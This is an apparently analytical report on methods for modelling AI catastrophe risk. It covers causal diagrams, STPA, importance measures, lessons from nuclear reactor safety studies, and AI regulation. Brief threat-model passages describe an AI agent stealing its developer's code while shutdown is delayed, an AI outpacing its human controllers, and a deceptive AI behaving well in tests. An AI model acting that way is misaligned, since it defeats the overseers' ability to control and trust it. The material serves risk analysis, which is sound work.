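A system-dynamics model tracks quantities that build up or drain away. Suppose an accident raises public alarm to 100 units, alarm halves every year, and developers slow down while it is above 20. Alarm is 100, 50 and 25 in the first three years, then 12.5, so the slowdown lasts three years. An accident that caused half as much alarm would slow them down for two years. *Beyond DAGs* (2019) points out that the parameters in such models are static and that experts often choose them.

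The same paper recommends fuzzy cognitive maps partly because they make it easier to combine experts' views. If one expert draws an arrow from racing to accidents and another draws one from accidents to racing, merging their diagrams creates a loop, which is allowed in a fuzzy cognitive map but not in a Bayesian network.

An agent-based model gives each developer its own rule. Suppose two developers each copy what the other did the previous year. If both race in year one, they race forever. If an accident makes one of them hold back for a year, they take turns racing from then on, and if it makes both hold back, the race ends for good. A single racing node with a probability of 0.5 would not show these differences.

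Experiments can suggest more realistic rules. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A small set of such conditional strategies could reproduce the pattern. Companies and governments may not behave like participants in an idealised game.

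Simulations can also examine which problems supervisors notice. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated a supervisor with more reports of AI problems than it could process. Each month it received, on average, 25 reports from the public, 12 from organised testing events and 5 from experts. Handling the highest-priority reports first dealt better with severe risks but could neglect systemic problems that the public reported. That neglect could discourage further reports and distort the supervisor's view of the risks. The researchers chose the parameters to resemble earlier findings qualitatively, so the simulation is better evidence that this feedback loop is possible than of how strong it is.

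*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of models in which AI development and regulation change together, finds few attempts to quantify the effects of proposed regulation. Most existing models also assume an arms race or a winner-takes-all contest, so a modeller who borrows one may be assuming the race they should be explaining.

### Looking for inadequate control

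System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then diagrams who controls what and what feedback they receive. For each control action, such as shutting down a system, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to omit it, take it, take it at the wrong time or continue it for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out why each dangerous case might happen.

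*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a hypothetical AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The loss to avoid is the agent stealing the company's code. In one scenario, the safety team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because of competitive pressure to finish important research. The team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough, and it lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. The agent steals the code, and the delay sets a precedent for the next incident.

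The shutdown mechanism works throughout this scenario. A fault tree could include "shutdown comes too late", but STPA leads the analyst to ask what the staff believed and who could overrule them. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. He picked four unsafe actions to illustrate the method and does not claim they are the most important.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to build a general list of ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. Several involve time. Regulators may relax rules after a period without accidents, even if the good record was luck. An organisation may depend so heavily on an AI that it is unwilling to switch the AI off. The AI may act faster than its human controllers can respond.

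The list covers one simple control loop while the system is operating. It leaves out the detailed workings of regulators, competing AI systems and self-improving AI, so it is not a model of the race. Barrett and colleagues also say that no hazard analysis can guarantee to find every route to loss of control.

STPA does not show which problem is most likely. Carlucci and colleagues, who used it with two related methods, chose not to rank their findings. They write that without operational data from AI developers, estimates of likelihood would falsely suggest a quantitative basis.

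### Catastrophes without a starting event

Some disasters have no single initiating event. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, contrast a sudden blackout in a power grid run by AI with slow damage to society, such as growing polarisation on social media. Touzet and colleagues define a risk scenario as a chain of events from a single hazard or initiating event to a concrete harm. Slow damage is hard to describe as such a chain because many small changes contribute and none stands out.

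Safeguards can weaken in the same way. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a developer might grant more exceptions to its access rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged as AI agents write more code. Each decision can be reasonable, but the same pressures push them all towards weaker control. Suppose that, before anything has gone wrong, three independent safeguards each drift from a 10 to a 30 percent failure rate. The probability that all three fail when needed rises from 0.1 to 2.7 percent.

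An ordinary problem may then set off a disaster that the original safeguards would probably have stopped. Barrett and colleagues, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warn against focusing on the trigger after such a disaster. An analyst who starts an event tree with the trigger should therefore let the later failure probabilities depend on how far the safeguards have drifted.

In other cases there may be no trigger at all. A modeller can then replace the starting event with levels that change over time, and define the top event as reaching a certain level by a certain date. Suppose a country's dependence on AI is low, medium or high, and starts low. Each year it moves up one level with probability 0.2, and medium dependence falls back to low with probability 0.1. High dependence is irreversible. The probability of reaching it is then:

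| After | Probability of high dependence |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% |
| 2 years | 4% |
| 5 years | 24% |
| 10 years | 54% |

A model of the first year alone would show no risk, because reaching the top level takes at least two steps. Over ten years the risk exceeds 50%, but it never rises by more than about 7 percentage points in any one year.

The levels still need observable definitions, such as failing the power-grid exercise mentioned earlier. The modeller also has to justify the assumption that high dependence is irreversible. If the country had a 10 percent chance each year of returning from high to medium dependence, the probability of being highly dependent after ten years would be about 40 percent. The model would then need another variable for whether the damage in the meantime was permanent.

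## Comparing interventions near the failure with interventions upstream

A government trying to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe could try to slow the race between developers, or it could pay for better safeguards against a particular failure. Jackson and colleagues observe that most analyses of catastrophic AI risk are still qualitative, which makes them hard to use for deciding which measures to prioritize. Adding probabilities solves this only if they describe how an intervention would change the risk, not just which conditions tend to occur together.

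### Observing a race and stopping one

Suppose powerful AI is near with probability 0.5. Racing has probability 0.8 if it is near and 0.2 if it is not, because developers compete harder when the prize looks close. The probabilities of catastrophe, which are again assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, are:

| | Racing | No racing |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is near | 20% | 15% |
| Powerful AI is not near | 2% | 1% |

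Powerful AI is near in 80 percent of the futures with a race, so the risk in those futures is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.164. In futures without a race, the risk is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.038. Racing therefore appears to add 12.6 percentage points to the risk.

Most of that difference exists because races tend to happen when powerful AI is near, which is dangerous even without a race. In this example, an agreement that stopped the race would not change how near powerful AI is. The probability of nearness stays at 0.5 whatever the policy:

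With a race imposed: 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11

With the race stopped: 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.08

Racing itself adds only 3 points. Nearness is a confounder, a common cause that makes racing look more harmful than it is.

Judea Pearl's do-operator marks the difference. P(C | no racing) is the probability of catastrophe in futures that happen to have no race, while P(C | do(no racing)) is the probability if somebody prevents one. To calculate the effect of an action, Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, delete the arrows into the variable, fix its value and leave the rest of the network alone. Write r for racing and n for nearness:

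Observing: P(C | r) = Σ P(n | r) × P(C | r, n), summed over both values of n

Acting: P(C | do(r)) = Σ P(n) × P(C | r, n), summed over both values of n

Galles and Pearl use a garden sprinkler to show how observing a variable differs from setting it. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that the season is probably dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season.

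With racing at its usual probability of 0.5, the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.164 + 0.5 × 0.038 = 0.101, or 10.1 percent. An agreement certain to prevent a race would lower the risk to 8.0 percent, a fall of 2.1 points. A modeller who used the 3.8 percent risk from futures without a race would predict a fall of 6.3 points, three times as large.

The 3.8 and 8.0 percent estimates are both correct, but they answer different questions. If the race dies down by itself, an observer should lower the estimate to 3.8 percent, partly because this suggests that powerful AI is further away. If a treaty ends the race, the estimate should be 8.0 percent. The philosopher Toby Ord draws the same distinction for climate change. People lowered the risk by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been, but when they discovered that temperatures would respond less to emissions than they had feared,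 only their estimate of the risk changed.

In an extreme case, racing would have no effect. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when two variables both copy a common cause, observing one makes the other certain, but setting it leaves the other's probability unchanged.

According to *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), observing a variable and acting on it give the same result once the analyst has accounted for variables that block every "back-door path". Here the only such path runs from racing back to nearness and then forward to catastrophe. A modeller who consults experts should therefore ask for all four risks in the table, because an expert asked only about "a world with a race" may imagine one in which powerful AI is also near.

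### Why racing can look irrelevant

Racing can also look less important than it is. In the first Bayesian network, racing made dangerous deployments and failed safeguards more likely, and a catastrophe happened exactly when both occurred. Once an investigator knows whether both occurred, learning whether there was a race adds nothing. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this screening off. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) explains, C screens off A from E if:

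P(E | A and C) = P(E | C)

Of 1,000 futures in that network, 120 have a race and both direct failures, and 20 have both failures without a race. All 140 end in catastrophe, and none of the other 860 do. An analyst who compares futures with the same direct failures will find no difference in the risk of catastrophe between those with a race and those without. Yet preventing the race would lower the overall risk from 14 to 4 percent.

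Screening off does not by itself show whether something is a cause. The encyclopedia gives two examples of the same pattern. Unprotected sex causes AIDS only by causing HIV infection, so among people who already have HIV, how they caught it should not affect their chance of developing AIDS. A falling barometer often precedes a storm but doesn't cause it, and the barometer adds no information once a forecaster knows the atmospheric pressure.

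A screening variable can lie between a cause and its effect, as HIV infection does, or come before two correlated events, as air pressure comes before the barometer reading and the storm. If the direct failures screen off racing from catastrophe, racing can still be what caused those failures. But if the nearness of powerful AI screened it off, racing would be like the barometer reading, and stopping it would not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

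### Holding safety effort fixed

A similar mistake is to ask how much racing matters "if safety effort stays the same". Suppose racing raises the probability of low safety effort from 0.25 to 0.75, and that the risk of catastrophe is:

| Safety effort | Racing | No racing |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3% | 2% |
| Low | 11% | 10% |

At either level of effort, racing adds only 1 percentage point of risk. But racing also raises the chance of low effort from 25 to 75 percent. The total risk is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 11 = 9 percent with a race and 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 percent without one. Stopping the race therefore removes 5 points, 4 of which come from the change in effort and are left out if effort is held fixed.

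*Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2016) uses a similar medical example. Assigning a treatment cures patients only if it changes whether they take the drug. If every patient would take the drug anyway, changing the assignment would cure nobody, even though the assignment is normally a reason patients take it.

The 1-point figure is still correct for a government that has already guaranteed high effort by law. Such a law would lower the risk with a race from 9 to 3 percent, and an agreement against racing would then remove only 1 more point.

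Nearness needs the opposite treatment in the earlier example, because there it was a cause of racing, not a result. We cannot tell from the probabilities alone which it is. Suppose instead that racing affects nearness. Racing has probability 0.5, and powerful AI is brought near with probability 0.8 if there is a race and 0.2 if there is not. Every combination of racing, nearness and catastrophe then has the same probability as before. But stopping the race now also delays powerful AI, so the risk falls to 3.8 percent instead of 8.0 percent.

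Causation could plausibly run in both directions for AI, since the prospect of powerful systems encourages racing and racing speeds up their arrival. A modeller can separate the two directions by using one node for how near powerful AI looks today and another for when it arrives. Modellers can't use a map such as MTAIR to estimate a policy's effect until someone has checked the direction of each arrow, because its arrows show inference and not necessarily causation.

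### Policies that change more than their target

The do-operator describes an unusually clean intervention, one that sets a single variable and affects everything else only through that variable. Shachter and Heckerman call the assumptions behind this "quite strong". In one of their examples, a software upgrade fixes a system's bugs but also introduces new ones.

An agreement against racing could have side effects too. Suppose it stops the open race but drives some work into secret laboratories, which raises the risk by 3 percentage points if powerful AI is near. In the original version of the example, the risk with the agreement becomes 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 9.5 percent, so the agreement lowers the risk by only 0.6 points instead of 2.1. To represent this, the modeller needs a separate arrow from the agreement to secrecy.

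A policy can also depend on circumstances. Shachter and Heckerman distinguish setting a variable to one value from choosing its best value for each state of its causes. They define the "value of control" as the most that a decision-maker should pay for the second ability. In the racing example without secret laboratories, stopping races when powerful AI is near removes 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 2 points of risk. Stopping them when it isn't near removes 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1 points. An agreement that took effect only when powerful AI was near would provide 95 percent of the benefit of stopping all races, if governments could recognise that moment early enough to act.

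### Importance measures

Engineers use importance measures to rank the events in a fault tree. Birnbaum's measure, which the mathematician Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed in 1969, compares the probability of the top event when event i is certain with its probability when event i is impossible:

I(i) = P(top event if i is certain) − P(top event if i is impossible)

Rausand's *Component Importance* gives two equivalent definitions. The first is the rate at which the top event's probability changes with the probability of event i. The second is the probability that the other events are in a state where event i decides whether the top event occurs.

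The first fault tree had a deployment probability of 0.3, a monitoring failure rate of 0.25 and a shutdown failure rate of 0.2. The table also includes two related measures that Rausand describes. Improvement potential is the fall in risk if the event became impossible, and risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if it became certain:

| Event | Birnbaum's measure | Improvement potential | Risk achievement worth |
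|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous system deployed | 0.40 | 12 points | 3.3 |
| Monitoring misses the misbehaviour | 0.24 | 6 points | 2.5 |
| Shutdown does not work | 0.225 | 4.5 points | 2.5 |

Lowering the probability of deployment by one percentage point would therefore reduce the risk by 0.4 points. Birnbaum's measure ranks events by how much such small changes would reduce the risk, but it doesn't account for how far anyone could change each event's probability. Improvement potential ranks events by how much the risk would fall if each were prevented entirely. Risk achievement worth is more useful for deciding which existing safeguards a developer most needs to keep.

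Birnbaum's measure and improvement potential can rank safeguards differently. Suppose either of two independent safeguards can stop a catastrophe, and they fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. Birnbaum's measure is 0.4 for the better safeguard and 0.1 for the worse one, because a failure of the better one is more likely to coincide with a failure of the other. Both have the same improvement potential, 4 percentage points, because each point cut from the better safeguard's failure rate lowers the risk more, but there are fewer points to cut.

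Rausand recommends using Birnbaum's measure to decide where better data would be worth collecting. A modeller can begin with rough estimates, calculate the measure for each event and spend most of the research time on the highest-scoring events.

However, as Rausand points out, the standard definition assumes that events are independent. Common causes such as racing therefore make it unusable without modification. In the first Bayesian network, learning that the safeguards have failed makes a race more likely, which raises the probability of a dangerous deployment from 0.30 to 0.35. If a saboteur disables the safeguards, the probability stays at 0.30. For comparing interventions, the measure should be 0.30, which the modeller gets by setting the failure with the do-operator rather than observing it.

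A modeller can apply the same idea to racing, which the fault tree does not include. In that network, the difference between forcing a race and preventing one is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20. This figure measures the effect of racing, not of any particular treaty.

### The value of information

Value-of-information analysis ranks research questions instead of events. The expected value of perfect information is how much better a decision-maker could do, on average, by learning the answer to a question before choosing.

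Suppose a government in the nearness example can sign an agreement that prevents racing, and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 units. The agreement reduces the expected loss by 4 units if powerful AI is near and by 0.2 if it is not, or by 2.1 overall, since the two cases are equally likely. If signing has drawbacks equivalent to 1.5 units, the government should sign, for an expected net gain of 0.6. If it could first learn whether powerful AI is near, it would sign only in that case, for an expected net gain of 0.5 × (4 − 1.5) = 1.25. The information is therefore worth 1.25 − 0.6 = 0.65 units.

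Its value depends on the cost of the agreement:

| Cost of the agreement | Choice without the information | Value of learning whether powerful AI is near |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Sign | 0 |
| 1.5 | Sign | 0.65 |
| 3 | Do not sign | 0.50 |
| 5 | Do not sign | 0 |

If the cost were 0.1 or 5 units, nothing the government learned would change its choice. An uncertainty can therefore greatly affect the total risk and still not be worth studying for this decision.

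Barrett's *Value of GCR Information* (2017) proposes a way to value research on global catastrophic risks without putting a price on lives. The method compares the cost of reducing risk before and after the research. Suppose the best known measure costs $10 million and removes 1 point of risk. Research then reveals one that costs $12 million and removes 2 points. At the old price, removing 2 points would have cost $20 million, so the finding is worth up to $8 million. Barrett averages this amount over the possible findings. He treats the result as an upper limit on research spending, because real studies rarely remove all uncertainty.

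### Two measures in the bow-tie

The bow-tie with racing added gave a 17.6 percent probability of loss of control. In that version, racing had a probability of 0.5 and multiplied the barriers' failure rates by 1.4, while its absence multiplied them by 0.6. An upstream measure might halve the chance of racing. One near the failure might lower the base failure rate of scalable alignment techniques from 0.45 to 0.35:

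| Measure | Probability of loss of control | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of racing | 10.3% | 7.3 points |
| Improve alignment techniques | 15.7% | 1.9 points |
| Both | 9.2% | 8.4 points |

The two reductions don't add up to 8.4 because better alignment techniques prevent fewer failures when races are less common. If racing is already half as likely, these techniques contribute only 1.1 points.

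The comparison is uneven because the agreement halves the chance of racing, while the improvement in alignment techniques cuts their failure rate by only 22 percent. Halving that failure rate would remove 4.3 points. To match the 1.9 points removed by the 22 percent cut, an agreement would need to lower the chance of racing only from 50 to about 43 percent.

The assumed multipliers produce the ranking, and weaker ones reverse it:

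| Multipliers with and without a race | Reduction from halving racing | Reduction from better alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 0.6 | 7.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 1.2 and 0.8 | 3.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 1.05 and 0.95 | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |

The multipliers also have to represent the effect of racing, not just its association with failure. In the original nearness example, futures with and without a race differed by 12.6 points, but racing caused only 3 of those points, or 24 percent. If racing caused the same share of the difference in the bow-tie, halving the chance of a race would remove about 1.7 points, slightly less than better alignment techniques would.

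The comparison also leaves out cost and feasibility. If an attempt either achieves its full reduction or does nothing, a treaty campaign has the larger expected benefit only if it is at least 26 percent as likely to succeed as the alignment programme. A treaty with a 10 percent chance of success would remove 0.7 points on average, while an alignment programme with a 50 percent chance would remove almost 1 point. A government with a fixed budget would also have to divide these figures by the cost of each attempt.

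### Many paths or a shorter chain

The main argument for acting upstream is that one measure can affect many paths. Racing influences all 17 preventive barriers in the adapted bow-tie, while scalable alignment is on only three of its six paths. Upstream measures may also help with failures that the modeller hasn't thought of. Suppose a model includes one path with a 3 percent risk and omits another that is equally likely. A safeguard that halves the listed risk removes 1.5 percentage points. An agreement that cuts both risks by 30 percent removes 1.8 points, but the model shows only 0.9 of them and so ranks the safeguard above the agreement.

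Downstream measures can also cover many paths. Barrett's fault tree of global catastrophes includes food stockpiles, which could reduce the harm from both asteroid impacts and nuclear war, while deflecting an asteroid helps only with impacts. For AI, an emergency plan for restoring power and communications might help after several kinds of failure.

Estimating the benefit of a measure near the failure requires fewer assumptions. To estimate the benefit of an agreement, a modeller needs to know how much it would reduce racing, how much less racing would improve the barriers, and how much better barriers would reduce loss of control. If each of these three effects could be half or twice the modeller's estimate, the benefit could be anywhere from an eighth to eight times the calculated benefit. For an improved shutdown mechanism, the modeller can skip the first two estimates, and engineers can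 test the mechanism directly, at least on existing systems. But a deceptive AI could behave well in the tests, and developers who trust the mechanism might take more risks.

The choice of measure also depends on who is choosing. A single developer can improve its own alignment techniques but can't end a race between several companies, so it gets little guidance from a ranking that puts the treaty first. It would do better to set racing to "yes" and compare the measures it can take itself. In the bow-tie, better alignment techniques remove 3.5 points when there is a race and 0.3 when there isn't.

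## Checking whether a finished model can be trusted

Analysts have to check a model of AI catastrophe without waiting for one to happen. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they estimated the probability of an accident that had not yet happened at any commercial power reactor. Outside experts criticised the estimate in detail, and a serious accident followed within months.

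### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

In the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), Norman Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees to estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. For the 100 reactors they expected the United States to have by about 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. They put the uncertainty in their probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

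The commission later asked a group under the physicist Hal Lewis to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds of a factor of five were "greatly understated".

One of their examples concerns control rods, which stop a reactor's chain reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods all fail, and knew that a single rod fails about once in 10,000 times. If the rods fail independently, the answer is one in a trillion. If all three fail in 1 percent of the cases in which one does, it is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two bounds:

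√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion

Lewis and colleagues found no reason to think that the truth was midway between the bounds on this scale. The ordinary average of the bounds is about one in two million, 500 times higher than the estimate. The lower bound, which they called absurd, had pulled the estimate down. It came from multiplying average failure rates as if the failures were independent, the same mistake as in the earlier example of three safeguards.

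*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* discusses other reviews of the study, done for the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body. It concludes that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. Both sets of reviewers therefore thought the range was too narrow, but they disagreed about where its centre should be.

### What Three Mile Island showed

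In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed. The operators turned off pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted.

In its history of the method, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission credits Rasmussen's team with recognising that small leaks could lead to core damage, whereas earlier safety work had concentrated on large pipe breaks. But the team had not identified a sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps. It had also studied only two reactors in detail, neither of the Three Mile Island design, and extended the results to 98 others.

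The accident is a weaker test of the probabilities. The table shows how likely the safety record was at three possible melt rates, first for the roughly 300 reactor-years without a melt that Lewis and colleagues counted, and then for the 400 or so that had passed by the time of the accident:

| Core melts per reactor-year | Chance of no melt in 300 reactor-years | Chance of at least one in 400 |
|---|---|---|
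| 1 in 20,000 (the study's estimate) | 99% | 2% |
| 1 in 4,000 (five times higher) | 93% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 33% |

Before the accident, the record did little to distinguish between these rates, because a clean record was likely at all of them. The accident favours the highest rate over the study's estimate by about 17 to 1. However, this calculation counts a partial melt as a core melt, and it ends the record just after an accident, when the record looks worst.

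Researchers at Los Alamos compared the accident with a different estimate. Their *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found it consistent with the study's probability for a similarly small release of radioactivity. Even after an accident, how a reviewer judges a model can depend on which of its outputs they choose to check.

A clean record is similarly uninformative about AI risk. The chance of going ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90 percent if the annual risk were 1 percent, and about 60 percent if it were 5 percent.

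### Why AI models are harder to check

Analysts can compare a model of flood risk with flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper on the expert workshop that AI modellers have no such outcomes to compare their models with, and that near misses are poorly documented. Rasmussen's team at least had failure records for pumps and valves.

There is also no agreed structure for these models, so when two groups model the same scenario with different kinds of diagram, their results are hard to compare. Most current models also treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware evade detection.

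Estimating every correlation separately is impractical. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 parameters have 45 pairs, and the 23 inputs on the left side of the 2026 bow-tie have 253. Adding a common cause such as racing can account for many of these correlations at once, but the modeller then has to estimate its effects. Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in such extra parameters can defeat the purpose of adding them.

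Many models also cover only a few of the possible scenarios, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that the models' totals may be lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but not that it is low enough. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 1 percent. If the modelled scenarios add up to 3 percent, the risk is over the limit, but if they add up to 0.5 percent, the omitted scenarios could still push it over.

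A partial model gives a true lower bound only if it doesn't overestimate the risk from the scenarios it includes. Suppose the 3 percent comes from a single scenario whose true risk is 0.4 percent, and the omitted scenarios add 0.3 percent. The true total is then 0.7 percent, so the model's estimate is too high even though it leaves out almost half of the risk.

### Checks that do not need a catastrophe

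The sensitivity test is one of several partial remedies the workshop produced. The modeller varies an input across its plausible range, and if the result barely changes, an error in that input matters less. But the test cannot reveal what the diagram leaves out. International governance scored low in the bow-tie's sensitivity test partly because the model had no node for racing, which governance might reduce.

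Jackson and colleagues also mention Shapley values, which divide a change in the result among the inputs that caused it. Suppose the probability that a developer deploys a dangerous system rises from 0.3 to 0.45, and the probability that safeguards fail rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The risk rises from 0.12 to 0.36, or by 24 percentage points. The share due to each input depends on which one changes first:

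| Order of changes | Due to deployment | Due to safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment first | 6 points | 18 points |
| Safeguards first | 12 points | 12 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 9 points | 15 points |

If a second group of experts supplies different inputs and the safeguards still have the larger share, the order of importance is stable. A model with a stable order is less vulnerable to errors in its inputs, but its structure can still be wrong.

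Testing a model one component at a time gets closer to real-world evidence and can reveal errors without a meltdown. Lewis and colleagues describe such a check. In a test at a German reactor of American design, staff found that the emergency shutdown system did not work. This was one failure in 659 reactor-years of experience. If such a fault lasts two weeks before a monthly test reveals it, the probability that the system is out of order when needed is 1/659 × 2/52, or about 6 in 100,000. That was four to five times the study's estimate.

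Jackson and colleagues suggest randomised trials that measure how much an AI system helps novices with a task such as hacking. The modeller can compare the result with the model's estimate. But most of the uncertainty may be in the step that is hardest to test. Suppose a path has four steps, and trials establish the probabilities of three almost exactly. If the fourth step is that managers overrule the safety team, and its probability could be anything from 5 to 50 percent, the probability of the whole path is still uncertain by a factor of ten.

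The modeller can also keep a list of assumptions, with the evidence for each and the events that would overturn it. In the 2017 study based on ASI-PATH, one weight depended partly on AI systems being poor liars. With such a list, a later user would have known to revise that weight when language models began to deceive people. The workshop's participants generally preferred updating a model after such changes to updating it only on a fixed schedule.

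### Do models agree on rankings?

Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models side by side. They argue that two models may give very different totals yet rank interventions in the same order, and that this agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals.

The argument works if the models disagree about something that affects every path equally. Suppose one modeller puts the total risk at 2 percent and another at 20 percent because they disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive. Both think that better monitoring would remove 30 percent of the risk and that an agreement to slow development would remove 20 percent, so both rank monitoring first. They may still disagree about whether to adopt it. If the drawbacks of monitoring are as bad as 1 percentage point of risk, it is worth adopting in the second model, where it removes 6 points, but not in the first, where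 it removes 0.6.

Models can also nearly agree on the total and disagree on the ranking. Two of the earlier versions of the bow-tie with racing differ only in how strongly racing affects the barriers:

| Multipliers with and without a race | Total risk | Reduction from halving racing | Reduction from better alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.8 | 13.7% | 3.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 1.05 and 0.95 | 12.5% | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |

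A policymaker who saw only the totals would probably think that the two models supported each other, yet they recommend different policies.

Agreement between models on a ranking is stronger evidence when the modellers worked independently. Suppose each of two models has a 70 percent chance of ranking two interventions correctly. If their errors are independent and they agree, the shared ranking is correct with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84 percent. If the second model copies the first one's structure and sources, the probability stays at 70 percent. AI risk modellers often use the same surveys and reports, so their models are probably somewhere between these cases. If all the models omit racing, they will all show no benefit from measures that work by reducing it.

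The reactor study gives some reason to trust rankings more than totals. Lewis and colleagues counted the study's information on the relative probabilities of accidents among its main successes, and the study had identified small leaks and human error as important before Three Mile Island. But they did not accept its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. A ranking is easier to trust when it compares similar events with similar evidence, such as the failures of two valves. It is harder to trust when it compares an international agreement with a technical safeguard, because the two are much less alike and the evidence about the agreement is much weaker.

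Averaging several models requires deciding how much weight to give each one. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging gives more weight to models with greater predictive skill. Weather forecasters can measure that skill every day, but someone averaging models of AI catastrophe has to choose the weights by judgment. Reporting each model's result separately, along with the assumption on which the models differ, preserves more information than averaging them.

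### What the law asks for

Developers now have legal reasons to produce such assessments. The European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as the default way to show compliance with the AI Act obligations that came into force on 2 August 2025.

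The Code's safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to identify and analyse systemic risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them if they are not, at least before putting a model on the market. Signatories will often have to use "at least the state of the art". Jackson and colleagues note that the measure on risk modelling does not define that phrase. A developer could therefore plausibly defend a simple tree of independent barriers as state of the art, and a regulator would have no agreed standard for rejecting it.

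California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains. The copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. They are death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

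- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Howard's clairvoyant could check the numbers in this definition, but deciding what counts as "materially contribute" takes judgment. The single-incident rule also excludes slow damage with no clear starting event, so a model built around the definition would omit gradual disempowerment.

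Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new advanced model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of assessments of internal use, normally every three months. Jackson and colleagues observe that this law, too, largely leaves the method's details open. It requires only summaries and allows redactions, for example to protect trade secrets, so outsiders may never see the calculation behind a conclusion.

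The Californian law could eventually help with validation. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and from 2027 the state must publish annual reports on them. But these reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so they may not show which safeguards failed together, which a modeller would need to know to test whether safeguards fail independently.

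### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can look for the following faults in any model of AI catastrophe. The top event comes first because the other checks depend on it:

| Fault | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined top event | Two careful readers disagree about whether an imagined case counts | Give both readers the same ten cases |
| Missing paths | Every path starts with the same kind of failure, and no branch covers other routes | Ask a second team to list paths without seeing the diagram |
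| Repeated barriers treated as separate | One measure appears on several paths, or under several names on one path, with a separate random draw each time | Make it fail everywhere at once and recalculate |
| Intervals too narrow | The experts' answers vary more than the model's result | Draw related inputs together instead of independently |
| Actors fixed in place | A new law or safeguard changes nobody's behaviour | Work out each actor's best choice before and after the change |
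| Arrows read as causes without argument | The modeller cites only a correlation, or gives no reason for the arrow | Look for a common cause, and ask what would happen if somebody set the first variable |
| Inputs that answer another question | The cited source has no such number, or gives it for a different event | Look up each important number in its source |

A barrier that has been counted twice can be hard to spot when it appears under different names. Suppose a path includes an "independent audit" and an "external evaluation", each of which misses a dangerous system with probability 0.3. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 0.09 that both miss it. But if the same firm does both with the same tests, they are one barrier and the correct figure is 0.3.

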